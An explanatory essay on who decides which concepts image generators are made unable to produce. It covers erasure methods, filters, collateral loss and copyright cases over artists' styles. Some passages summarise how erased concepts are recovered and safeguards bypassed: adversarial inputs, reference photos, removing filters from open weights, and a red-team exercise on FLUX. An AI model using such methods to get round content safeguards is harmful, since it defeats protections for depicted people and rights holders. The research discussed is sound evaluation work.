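# Who should decide which concepts generative models are made unable to produce

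## What it means to make a model unable to produce something

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request, called a prompt. Most of the image generators that researchers have tried to restrict are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by the prompt. The pictures such a model can produce depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training it on examples.

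Researchers use the word concept for anything a model can depict or describe on request. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives the examples of the Eiffel Tower, the style of a Van Gogh painting, freedom and nudity. People and historical events are also concepts. Developers train image models on enormous collections of pictures and captions from the web, which nobody can filter completely (*VisualErase*, 2026). The models can therefore imitate living artists, draw recognisable people and produce explicit images. Companies, rights holders, courts and governments have all wanted particular concepts removed.

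How long such a change lasts depends partly on who holds the weights. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own computers and users only send prompts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights.

### Four places to stop a portrait

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a portrait of Donald Trump. The request can fail because of the training data, the weights, the filters around the model or the rules of the product.

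Adobe prevented this portrait through its choice of training data. Adobe says it trained its image generator, Firefly, on public domain content and on licensed content, such as its own stock photographs. Ely Greenfield, a chief technology officer at Adobe, said that Firefly has never "seen" a picture of Trump or Joe Biden, according to The Stack's *Adobe's new generative AI model*. The stock library includes news photographs, but Adobe excludes this editorial content and limits Firefly to public figures whose pictures the library offers for commercial use (Adobe, 2024). Whoever assembles the data has control at this stage, but has to use it before training starts.

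A user who asks Adobe's Firefly for a picture of a famous person can get a picture of someone else. When a reporter asked for Trump waving to a crowd, Firefly drew a different man, which GZERO Media's *Adobe's Firefly is impressive and promises it's copyright safe* attributed to content rules about politics. In the Adobe forum thread *Cannot generate picture of specific people*, a customer said the software had dropped Elon Musk's name from the prompt and drawn a random person. In May 2026 an Adobe community manager wrote in another thread, *The limit to Firefly's AI*, that Firefly leaves out celebrities and historic figures by design. Photographs missing from the training data, a filter on names or a company policy could each produce this result, so the user can't tell the cause from the picture alone.

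If a developer leaves a politician's face out of the training data, the model still can't produce it after being downloaded, because the weights never captured the face. The person who downloads the model can add the face by training it further on photographs of the politician. Outsiders usually have trouble seeing what a developer left out. Black Forest Labs, which makes the open-weight FLUX image models, describes its filtering in general terms. Its *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) mentions steps against harmful and illegal content. The European Open Source AI Index found no list of data sources for one of the company's models, FLUX.2 [dev].

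If a model has already learned a face, its developer can change the weights to remove it, which is called concept erasure. One common method is to keep training the model until the unwanted name produces the picture that a more general word would. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) gives the example of "Van Gogh" coming to mean "artist". In the same way, a politician's name might come to mean "man in a suit". Anyone can do this to an open-weight model, but only the developer can do it to a closed one. The user is not told that a concept has been erased. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) observes that an edited model typically responds to the erased name with a coherent but unrelated picture, much as an ordinary model responds to a string of random letters.

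Every downloaded copy of the weights includes the edit, which makes it attractive to a company that gives its weights away. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes several rounds of extra training that suppress sexual images of children and sexual images of real people made without their consent. The company expects these edits to be harder to undo than in other models, but it did not directly measure how well they withstand further training. Kim and Qi also classify as concept erasure some techniques that steer the image during generation without changing the weights. Like a filter, these can be removed from a downloaded model, because whoever runs it can leave out the extra code.

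A filter is a check outside the model that blocks a prompt or a finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document from September 2026, describes the checks for a closed model. A language model first compares the request with company policy and can refuse it. A second model then examines the text and any uploaded images, and later the new picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested these checks together, using prompts its staff designed to provoke violations. In the political category, for one of the two image models on offer, 90.4% of the prompts led to an acceptable picture, the filters blocked 9.2%, and 0.35% led to a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. Because the prompts were designed to provoke violations, these figures don't measure how often the filters block harmless requests, such as one for a plain portrait of a president.

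The company that runs the service controls its filters. Users will often notice a filter because no picture arrives, though they may not know why. A downloaded model has no filters unless its new operator installs them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that an open-weight model's weights cannot carry a safeguard that belongs to the surrounding system. A filter also leaves the model's internal knowledge unchanged, as *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes, so anyone who removes the filter can get the portrait again.

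Product rules are the usage policies and licences that users accept. OpenAI's policies, for instance, forbid political deepfakes of real people. Companies use these rules to decide what their filters should detect and to justify banning users, but the rules don't block anything by themselves. Companies write the rules and anyone can read them, so they are the easiest of the four restrictions to see, though it may be unclear how they apply to a particular portrait.

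Licence rules still formally apply after a model is downloaded. Black Forest Labs requires users of its FLUX.2 [dev] weights to run filters or review the output by hand, and says it may check known operators at random. The official download page, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, requires visitors to accept the licence before they can reach the files. A second page, Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]*, offers the same unmodified weights under the same licence terms, but lets people download them without agreeing to those terms. Black Forest Labs also acknowledges that nobody can fully withdraw the copies of a model after its release, so the developer cannot correct a mistake in every copy.

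### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, wrote their paper because people had begun to use the term machine unlearning for two different goals. Removal takes the influence of particular training data out of the model. Suppression stops certain content from appearing in the outputs, or at least makes it rarer, whatever the weights still contain. The difference can matter in law. A statute that demands deletion of a person's data may not be satisfied by a filter, while somebody who only wants the pictures to stop may not care what remains inside. (The right to erasure in European data protection law raises this problem for names and personal data.)

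Deleting information from a trained model is difficult because training spreads the effect of each example over the weights, and nobody can point to the part that came from one photograph. A developer can instead remove the photograph from the training set and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call this the gold standard, but it is often prohibitively expensive for today's large models. Some cheaper methods give the same guarantee, but only if the developer organised the original training with later deletion in mind. Others adjust the existing weights and come with a mathematical argument that the result resembles a retrained model, but the argument relies on assumptions that do not always hold in practice. Researchers developed nearly all of the methods in this last group for simpler systems, such as classifiers that choose between "cat" and "dog".

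A developer could pay for the gold standard and retrain without any photograph it can identify as Trump. Bogen and colleagues give several reasons why the retrained model might still produce a recognisable portrait of him.

Deleting something from a model's training data may not make the model unable to produce it, because models generalise. A language model can still produce a deleted telephone number, for example, because it has learned from other examples what telephone numbers look like. A particular face is probably harder to produce by chance than a particular number, but a user can describe hair, build, clothes and setting in as much detail as they like.

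A concept can also remain in material that nobody thought to delete. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image model, used only pictures under Creative Commons licences, so its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It does contain people's own photographs, including some from visits to Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model generates a figure that a court could find substantially similar to the character. This single demonstration doesn't show how often this happens, but it is enough to show that filtering the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will be unable to produce a concept. If developers tried to remove a politician, the equivalent material would be crowd scenes, caricatures, carnival masks and photographs with no name in the caption.

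Anyone who also tries to delete these leftovers has to decide where the concept ends. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. A developer could delete every copyrighted image of the character it can find and still leave in pictures of people in Halloween costumes. Or it could delete everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form, which might well work but would also remove a great deal that nobody wanted to lose. No technical fact determines where between these two the line should be drawn.

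Users can also supply the missing information themselves. Bogen and colleagues cite earlier work on "ununlearning", in which a prompt supplies the deleted knowledge and the model reasons with it as though it had never been deleted. This is even simpler with image models. FLUX.2 [dev] accepts a reference picture of a character without extra training, so a user might upload the politician's photograph.

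Suppression avoids some of these difficulties because it acts on the output directly, wherever the ability to produce it came from. But the system then has to recognise what it is supposed to withhold. A filter against images of Spiderman or a particular politician needs to have learned what that figure looks like, most likely from pictures, so the concept stays in the system even if it is gone from the model.

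### A matter of degree

Specialists disagree about whether concept erasure removes a concept from a model or suppresses it. According to *AEGIS* (2026), which introduces a new erasure method, fine-tuning the weights can fundamentally remove a concept. Bogen and colleagues class such edits as suppression, because the model has already learned from the training data and the developer is steering it away from what it learned. Xie and colleagues also say concept erasure aims to suppress a concept, and they treat removing training data as the task of machine unlearning. For language models, *SoK* (2025) calls suppression the more pragmatic choice, because true removal often requires modifying every parameter and is hard to guarantee even then.

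Lu and colleagues investigated the disagreement by testing whether seven erasure methods had destroyed a concept or only taught the model to avoid it. All seven did well when the researchers typed the erased name. The results diverged when the researchers tried other ways to recover the concept, such as searching for unusual inputs or giving the model part of a picture to complete. Some methods failed easily, and some that resisted one kind of test failed another. The methods that resisted best also tended to do more damage to unrelated concepts. So a plain prompt that fails to produce the portrait is weak evidence that the model has lost the ability to draw it, and a developer who wants stronger assurance may have to accept more damage to unrelated concepts.

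Developers also report reductions in what their models produce, not complete inability. Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm, Cinder, to attack its FLUX.2 models with methods including disguised wording, scrambled spelling and uploaded photographs. Extra training had reduced successful attacks by between 77% and 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. This is a large reduction, but some attacks still succeeded. The result also comes from roughly 4,000 prompts and may not hold for others.

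Bogen and colleagues doubt that better techniques will close the gap soon. They warn policymakers against expecting a model that can do "everything but X", which they compare to a computer that runs every program except the harmful ones. A machine as limited as a toaster cannot design a weapon, but it cannot do most other things either. They suggest that judges and regulators ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, rather than whether the forbidden output has become impossible. Someone then has to decide which steps are reasonable and which concepts they should apply to.

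### Who might decide

Many parties could claim that role in the case of the portrait. The developer selects the data and trains the weights. The platform that offers the model to the public sets the filters and product rules. OpenAI is both developer and platform, while an open-weight model may run on thousands of platforms unknown to its developer. A rights holder, such as the photographer, can refuse a licence or object to a style. The depicted person can object to the use of their face, and after a death the heirs may try to. Users also have a say, especially with open weights, where they can add a restriction or train the missing concept back in. A legislature can ban a category of output, a regulator can interpret and enforce the ban, and a court can order a change in a single dispute.

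Four questions apply to any such decision, whoever makes it.

- **Who could ask for the removal?** Lawyers call this standing. The politician might have it, or a party, a voter or nobody outside the company.
- **Who drew the boundary of the concept?** "Portraits of Trump" may or may not include a cartoon, an impersonator, a childhood photograph or another man of the same name.
- **Who checked what else was lost?** An erasure can damage neighbouring concepts that nobody meant to touch, which is collateral loss. A filter can refuse lawful pictures that the rule was never meant to cover, which is over-blocking. Neither shows up in a test that counts only how often the forbidden portrait appears.
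- **Who could appeal?** The politician may think the restriction too weak, and a cartoonist may think it too broad. A cartoonist who asks for the president and receives a stranger in a suit may not even know that there is a decision to appeal.

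## Removing an artist's style from a model's weights, and what else is lost

Users of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight diffusion model, discovered that they could imitate an artist by adding "in the style of" and the artist's name to a prompt. Training a later version on filtered data took 150,000 hours of processor time. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that takes less computation, Erased Stable Diffusion, which changes the weights of the already trained model and needs only the artist's name.

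### Training a model away from a name

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to pictures and having the model predict that noise. Each step of generation subtracts some of the predicted noise, and a picture often takes about 50 steps.

At each step the model makes two predictions. The conditional prediction uses the prompt, and the unconditional prediction uses an empty one. The difference between them is the effect of the prompt, and a technique called guidance exaggerates it:

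guided prediction = unconditional + α × (conditional − unconditional)

A common value for α is 7.5. Erased Stable Diffusion uses the same difference with the sign reversed, as a target for further training:

training target = unconditional − η × (conditional − unconditional)

Here η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose one of the thousands of numbers the model predicts is 0.2 unconditionally and 0.5 for "Kelly McKernan", an American artist. The name raises the number by 0.3. With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so after training the name lowers the number by 0.3, assuming the unconditional prediction hasn't moved. Guidance with α at 7.5 magnifies the difference, so the original model would use 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45, and the edited one 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05.

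The engineer runs two copies of the model. A frozen copy supplies the predictions on the right-hand side of the formula, and the other is trained to match the target over 1,000 small updates. The model itself generates the half-finished pictures used for training, so nobody has to collect the artist's paintings. Nobody has to describe the style either, because it is defined as whatever the model already associates with the artist's name.

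The engineer chooses which weights to train, and this affects how far the erasure reaches. Training only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, removes Van Gogh's style when a prompt contains his name and mostly preserves other artists' styles. Training the remaining layers removes traces of his style from all images, including those in other painters' styles. Gandikota and colleagues recommend the first method for artists and the second for objects and nudity.

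### Five styles and thirteen judges

The researchers chose McKernan, who was already suing the makers of Stable Diffusion, along with Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*, because people had reported that the model imitated them. No artist had asked them to remove a style.

Thirteen people then judged the results, giving about 170 answers each. They saw five real works by an artist and a sixth picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. When the sixth picture was also a real work by the artist, the rating averaged 3.85. Imitations from the unedited model averaged 3.21, and those from the edited model averaged 1.12. Imitations made with two other techniques, which steer each picture during generation without changing the weights, averaged 2.00 and 2.22.

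The study also included real works by similar artists, such as Kirbi Fagan for McKernan. These averaged 3.16, slightly below the model's imitations. So the judges could hardly tell an imitation of an artist from a similar artist's own work, and a rule against pictures that look like McKernan's would probably also apply to some of Fagan's.

To check whether the edit damaged other styles, Gandikota and colleagues asked the same judges about artists whose names they had not erased. The judges accepted pictures from the edited model as genuine more often than those from rival techniques, although some of the other styles did change. People can often recover erased concepts, so the paper's claim that users cannot circumvent the edit even if they have the weights was too optimistic.

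The damage was easier to measure with objects. The researchers used the global version to erase ten objects, one at a time, and had an image classifier identify what the edited models generated. On average, recognition of the erased object fell from 78.2% of pictures to 12.6%, and recognition of the other nine fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing the French horn did the most harm, cutting recognition of the other nine from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing churches mostly failed, often removing little more than their crosses.

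Raising η erases the concept more thoroughly but does more damage to unrelated images. In a test that erased nudity, raising η from 1 to 10 increased the share of cases removed from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on unrelated objects from 7% to 34%. No value of η is correct, so whoever runs the training has to decide how much harm to other pictures to accept for a more thorough removal.

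### Giving a name a new meaning

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), by some of the same researchers, describes a second method, usually called UCE. It computes the new weights directly, without training.

A text encoder first turns a name into a list of numbers, written c. The cross-attention layers multiply c by two grids of learned numbers. One result, the key, helps determine where in the picture the name has an effect, and the other, the value, determines what it contributes. UCE replaces each old grid, W_old, with the grid W that makes this sum as small as possible:

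Σ (erased names) ‖W c − W_old c\*‖² + Σ (protected names) ‖W c − W_old c‖²

Here c\* is a replacement concept. If the replacement for "Kelly McKernan" is "art", the first part of the sum pulls the output for her name towards the original output for "art". The second part holds the outputs for protected names where they were. Because every term is a squared distance, ordinary algebra gives the best W in a single calculation, which takes less than a minute.

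The engineer supplies a list of names to erase, a list of names to protect and a replacement for the erased names. Artists on neither list have no explicit protection, but the researchers found that protecting some artists also reduced the damage to unlisted ones.

Researchers tested how many styles a model could lose by erasing the styles of some artists from a set of 1,000 and protecting the rest. They then had the model illustrate 30,000 everyday captions unrelated to those artists. The CLIP score in the table measures how well a picture matches its caption, and FID measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real photographs.

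| Artists erased | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 1 | 31.35 | 14.37 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

Erasing up to 100 artists hardly affected the model's everyday pictures. By 500, those pictures had deteriorated badly, even though the other 500 artists were protected. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to draw well at all.

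### From a hundred names to two thousand

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed *MACE* to erase 100 concepts with less damage. MACE first edits the words around a name, because the text encoder spreads traces of the name into the rest of the prompt. It then trains a small add-on for each concept and merges them all into the weights with a calculation similar to UCE's.

MACE's main test was to erase 100 celebrities from a model while keeping 100 others. Software that recognises famous faces identified the erased group in 4.3% of pictures, down from 96.5%, and the retained group in 84.6%, down from 93.9%. Shared first names caused some of the collateral loss. Bill Clinton was on the list to erase and Bill Murray on the list to keep, and an edit to "Bill Clinton" can easily damage pictures of other people named Bill. The early steps of generation settle only the vague outline of a face, which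 could belong to either man, so MACE concentrates its training on later steps, when the identity emerges. Without this focus on later steps, the software recognised the retained celebrities in only 61.8% of pictures.

Lu, Wang and colleagues erased 100 artists' styles and kept 100 others. They had no software that could recognise an artist reliably, so they relied on CLIP scores. The score fell from 29.6 to 22.6 for erased artists, but only from 28.9 to 28.6 for retained ones. This is weaker evidence than the face test, because a low CLIP score means that a picture matches its prompt poorly, which could happen because the picture is bad, even if the style remains.

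They ran UCE on the same 100 styles, and its FID on everyday captions was 77.7 (lower is better). UCE's developers had reported 15.1 for the same number of artists. The likely reason for the gap is the protected list, which had 900 artists in the original test and probably only 100 in this one. If so, how well the model still draws ordinary scenes can depend on the length of a list that users never see.

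MACE's combined score for erasing and preserving declined as the number of erased celebrities rose from 10 to 100, and its developers warned that it might not be able to handle thousands. In April 2026, Seo, Lee and colleagues erased 2,072 concepts at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4 (*Erasing Thousands of Concepts*): 949 celebrities, 430 characters and 693 artistic styles. They used a mixture of experts, a set of small networks with a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. The networks learn to change the text signal for an erased name and leave other text unchanged.

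Seo and colleagues doubted that software could judge styles, so they asked 203 people whether each picture still showed the concept in its prompt and whether the quality was acceptable. Participants answered that the style was still there 13% of the time for erased styles and 72% of the time for 430 styles the researchers had meant to keep. MACE scored 31% and 32% on the same two groups, so at this scale it no longer distinguished between artists to remove and artists to keep. UCE did no better, with 25% and 24%.

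People won't recognise every style even in an untouched model's images, so the 72% should be read against a baseline. SAFREE, a rival method, changed so little that people still saw 83% of the "erased" styles and 87% of the retained ones. If an unedited model would also score roughly 87%, the new method lost about one in six of the retained styles. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, Seo and colleagues tried a smaller batch of 515 concepts, including 151 styles. People still saw 28% of the erased styles and 74% of the retained ones.

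Results from other recent models are harder to interpret. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) replace the layer that passes information from the prompt to the image with a near-copy made of separable features. They then redirect the features that respond to an unwanted name so that the model treats the name like an empty prompt. They tested ten broad styles, including Cubism, watercolour and Van Gogh, and counted a removal as successful when a classifier failed to recognise the style.

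On FLUX.1, UCE succeeded by this measure in 67% of pictures and the new method in 89%. These rates mean little without the unedited model's rate for comparison. The classifier recognised only 32% of the styled pictures from the unedited FLUX.1, so that model would score about 68%, and UCE apparently achieved nothing there. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the unedited model would score about 38%, while UCE scored 62% and the new method 70%.

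### Why similar concepts suffer

A calculation shows how erasing one concept can damage another. Suppose each concept is an arrow of length 1, and the similarity of two concepts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the style to erase is (1, 0), a similar style with cosine 0.8 is (0.8, 0.6). Deleting the first direction from the model reduces the similar style to (0, 0.6), so it keeps 60% of its length. A distant style with cosine 0.1 is about (0.1, 0.995), and it keeps 99.5%. In general, a concept keeps √(1 − cosine²) of its length.

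Real edits are less crude, since they usually redirect a concept and can protect other concepts. But in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (September 2026), Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues concluded that no method can avoid the damage altogether when concepts overlap.

They replaced the arrows with regions. For each prompt, they recorded the model's internal activity at one layer partway through generation. The patterns that lead to pictures of horses fill one region, and those for donkeys fill another that partly overlaps it. The overlap coefficient κ is the share of the target concept's region that other concepts also occupy. They estimated κ at 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

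Their argument starts from a strict definition of erasure: whatever the prompt, a horse must appear with a probability of at most ε. A prompt that used to give a horse every time must therefore lose at least 1 − ε of that probability. They assume that moving the internal pattern by some distance can change the probability by at most L times that distance. The pattern for a horse then has to move by at least (1 − ε)/L. Since a share κ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts, the edit moves some of their patterns too. Writing γ for the average distance that the other concepts move, the result is:

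γ ≥ κ (1 − ε) / L

If κ is above zero, perfect erasure (ε = 0) rules out perfect preservation (γ = 0). The proof needs a further regularity assumption to get from the horse region to the other concepts, because κ is a share of the target's region, while γ is an average over prompts for everything else. The formula describes movement inside the model, so it took experiments to find out how much of the damage people would see.

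Wang and colleagues tested thirteen erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles as targets. They measured how often the target disappeared when a prompt named it, and how much of the original model's ability to draw neighbouring concepts remained. No method scored above 90% on the first measure and above 80% on the second. STEREO, the most aggressive method, removed the target from 99.8% of pictures but kept 18% of the ability to draw its neighbours. UCE removed 81% and kept 89%, and Erased Stable Diffusion scored 81% on both. TRUST, which changes only the parts of the network most closely tied to the target, scored 94% and 76%.

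The damage also grew with the overlap. After STEREO erased castles, the model kept 32% of its ability to draw neighbours such as palaces, but after STEREO erased dogs, it kept only 2% of its ability to draw their neighbours. The neighbours of dogs moved 3.4 times as far inside the model as the neighbours of castles, close to the ratio of the two κ values, which is 3.3. Five more targets, including snakes, trees and cars, showed the same pattern, though there were too few to be conclusive.

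These experiments targeted only objects, not artistic styles or people, so applying the result to painters is an extrapolation. It is plausible, given how far the global erasure of Van Gogh spread and how alike McKernan's and Fagan's work looked to the judges. The estimate of κ also depends on when it is taken during generation. For castles it was 0.27 halfway through and 0.77 at an earlier step, although the ranking of the concepts stayed much the same. The researchers could not measure κ usefully on FLUX, but erasing dogs, cats or castles there with Erased Stable Diffusion still left the model with only 36% to 41% of its ability to draw neighbouring concepts, compared with at least 95% for unrelated objects.

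### What should appear instead

A model still has to produce some picture for an erased name, and the choice of replacement affects how much else the model loses. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, using 25 concepts in five groups, such as dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. In each group they erased one concept seven times, with a different replacement each time: a synonym, two closely related concepts, the general category, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt.

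Replacing the erased concept with a synonym did the least damage to other concepts, but it also erased the least, because the model went on drawing much the same thing. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. In all five groups, the best replacement was a close relative that was not a synonym. For example, the model kept more of its ability to draw other dogs when the English springer, a breed of spaniel, was replaced with a Clumber spaniel than when it was replaced with the empty prompt.

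Erasing one concept could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. The damage was mostly limited to related concepts, whatever replaced the erased one, but oboes and bell cotes (small open structures that hold church bells) got worse whichever concept the researchers erased, even Taylor Swift or Van Gogh. The original model drew these two correctly only about 60% of the time. If styles behave the same way, which this experiment did not examine, removing one artist's style would be most likely to damage the styles the model already imitates poorly.

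Bui and colleagues built a method that automatically searches for the best replacement. When it erased five objects at once, the model still drew the other five recognisably in 95.6% of pictures, compared with 49.5% for UCE, though UCE erased the target objects slightly more effectively. The advantage was much smaller on the five styles from the Erased Stable Diffusion study, where the method preserved other artists a little better than its closest competitor but erased the chosen one a little less. The researchers measured this with CLIP scores and used no human judges.

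The replacement matters even more when requests arrive one after another, as they would if artists could ask for removal at any time. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) erased 100 styles in succession, replacing each with "art". With UCE, the CLIP score for everyday captions fell from 26.5 to 14.0, and the score for styles that were meant to be kept fell from 28.2 to 15.8.

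This happens partly because every edit disturbs the model's response to the same word, "art". The disturbances add up and affect any prompt whose meaning lies partly in the direction of "art". Edits that push the output in similar directions also reinforce one another. The squared size of the total disturbance from 100 edits includes 100 terms from individual edits and 9,900 from pairs, so the interactions can soon outweigh the edits themselves. Wu and colleagues reduced both effects by holding the response to "art" fixed and steering new edits away from the directions of earlier ones. After 100 removals, everyday captions scored 25.4 and the surviving styles 25.7. The erased styles changed less than under most other methods, so some of the improvement came from gentler erasure.

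Choosing the replacement is an editorial decision as well as a technical one. An engineer who replaces "Kelly McKernan" with "art" is deciding what art looks like when no particular artist made it. If the engineer follows the advice to pick a similar artist, the replacement might be Kirbi Fagan, and people who ask for McKernan would get something closer to Fagan's work. That would probably preserve the most other styles, but Fagan may not want to be the substitute. Seo and colleagues blend three other concepts into each replacement, which is meant to produce something that resembles none of them. They left those concepts out of the group they tested for survival, so their scores don't show what happened to those artists.

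In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the lists, chose the replacements and decided which losses to measure. None of the methods gives artists a way to object to a removal, to collateral loss or to being used as another artist's replacement. An artist who suspected a change to an open-weight model could compare the old and new versions, but users of a closed model generally can't once the company has withdrawn the old one.

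## Artists and studios who ask to be excluded

Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of dragons and battles, was among the artists people named most often in Stable Diffusion prompts in 2022. That September, MIT Technology Review reported about 93,000 uses of his name on a site that collects prompts. Rutkowski objected publicly, but nobody had asked the erasure researchers to remove a style.

An artist such as Greg Rutkowski could ask a company not to train on his paintings, not to reproduce them, or not to imitate his style. People often confuse these requests, but a company can grant one without granting the others. For example, a model trained without Rutkowski's paintings may still learn his style from his imitators, and a model that never copies his paintings can still produce new ones that look like his.

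| Request | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not train on my work | Depends on whether a court finds fair use | Commercial training needs permission, if the copying happens in the UK | The owner can opt out |
| Do not reproduce my work | Yes, if the output is substantially similar | Yes, if the output takes a substantial part | Yes, if the output recognisably reuses the work's expression |
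| Do not imitate my style | No | No | No |

### What the law grants

Copyright covers particular pictures, not an artist's style. The TRIPS trade agreement, which binds all three jurisdictions, extends copyright to expressions but not to ideas or methods. An American court explained in 1972 that Picasso could copyright his Cubist portrait of three women, but any other artist could paint three women in a Cubist style.

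The line between style and expression is not always clear. In 1987 another American court found that the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of the view from Manhattan. The judge treated style as one ingredient of expression, but the poster had also copied details of Steinberg's buildings. So a similar style can help prove that someone copied a picture, but it isn't enough alone.

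American law has no special rule for training. A company that copies pictures to train a model can claim fair use, and the judge then weighs, among other things, the purpose of the copying and the harm to the market for the originals. If the defence succeeds, the copying is lawful even if the artist objects. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, listed three decisions as of July 2026, all of them about text. One judge rejected the defence for ROSS, a company that had used Thomson Reuters' legal material. Another accepted it for Anthropic's training but not for its library of pirated books. A third ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had argued their case poorly, but indicated that such training would usually be unlawful. In *AI Trends for 2026* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster sees a growing consensus that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative,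 which favours fair use, but sharp disagreement on other points.

Britain's copyright exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) covers only non-commercial research. This restriction gives artists limited protection because developers can train abroad. The British government proposed an opt-out system in December 2024. After a long campaign by artists and musicians, it said in March 2026 that it no longer had a preferred option.

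The EU allows commercial text and data mining of any work that the miner can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the right. Lawyers had disagreed about whether this exception covers training generative models. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, concluded that it generally does, though the judges don't have to follow him (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). The case, a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google, was mostly about chatbot answers. Szpunar considered the training questions hypothetical and warned that some of his views on such matters were provisional (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

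The form of an opt-out can decide whether it works. Hannes Snellman's *Text and Data Mining for AI Training* lists metadata and website terms among the possible machine-readable forms. But in December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court ruled against Robert Kneschke, a photographer who had sued LAION, the group that compiled the picture links used to train Stable Diffusion. His stock agency had stated its objection in ordinary prose, and the court did not accept that software could have read this in 2021. An opt-out also comes too late for any model already trained on the pictures.

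Szpunar proposed that a provider should be responsible when its chatbot's answers recognisably reuse an article's expression, if such reuse is part of the business model or the provider hasn't taken credible measures against it. Facts would remain free to use. His opinion is about press publishers, so it applies to painters only by analogy. A court that followed this reasoning for pictures would give companies a strong reason to install filters, but no reason to block a style.

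### The lawsuits against image generators

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counts 138 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States by the end of August 2026. One of the oldest is Andersen v. Stability AI, which three visual artists filed in January 2023. The defendants are now Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. Rutkowski later joined the plaintiffs. Kelly McKernan, one of the original three, is not among the eight artists named in the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026).

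The artists who sued Stability AI objected to works generated "in the style" of their own, according to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, but their central claims concern copying. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed two theories to proceed. One is that the model is an infringing copy because it embodies the artists' works, and the other is that distributing the model amounts to distributing those works. According to NYU JIPEL, a law journal, he noted that both theories depend on whether the model contains the works in some form.

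The artists' claim that comes closest to protecting their styles is about the use of their names. Midjourney's chief executive shared a list of about 4,700 artists whose styles the product could imitate, and Judge Orrick let the artists argue that this falsely implied that they endorsed the product. Winning that claim would restrict how Midjourney advertises, but the model could still produce the same images.

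Orrick has not ruled on fair use. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit* (2026) lists the hearing for November 2026 and then for February 2027. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that he has since moved it to 29 September 2027 at the artists' request. The case will be more than four and a half years old by then.

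Getty Images, the picture agency, sued Stability AI in Britain and lost most of its case in November 2025. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training, admitting that it had no evidence the training took place in the UK (Tobitt 2025, Press Gazette). It also dropped its claim about outputs. Stability had by then blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures, which gave Getty what it wanted from that claim. In effect, a private lawsuit led to a filter without a judge having to decide what it should block.

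The remaining question was whether Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into Britain by offering the model there. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an "article" under the statute (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it doesn't store or reproduce the works. A week later, a Munich court came to the opposite conclusion about song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Getty is also suing Stability in California, according to Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025).

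Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over both training and outputs, and Warner Bros. followed. The studios have an easier argument than the painters because copyright does protect distinctive characters. Disney and Universal's complaint included pictures of Darth Vader and the Minions that Midjourney had generated. The studios also pointed out that Midjourney already blocked violence and nudity and could do the same for characters.

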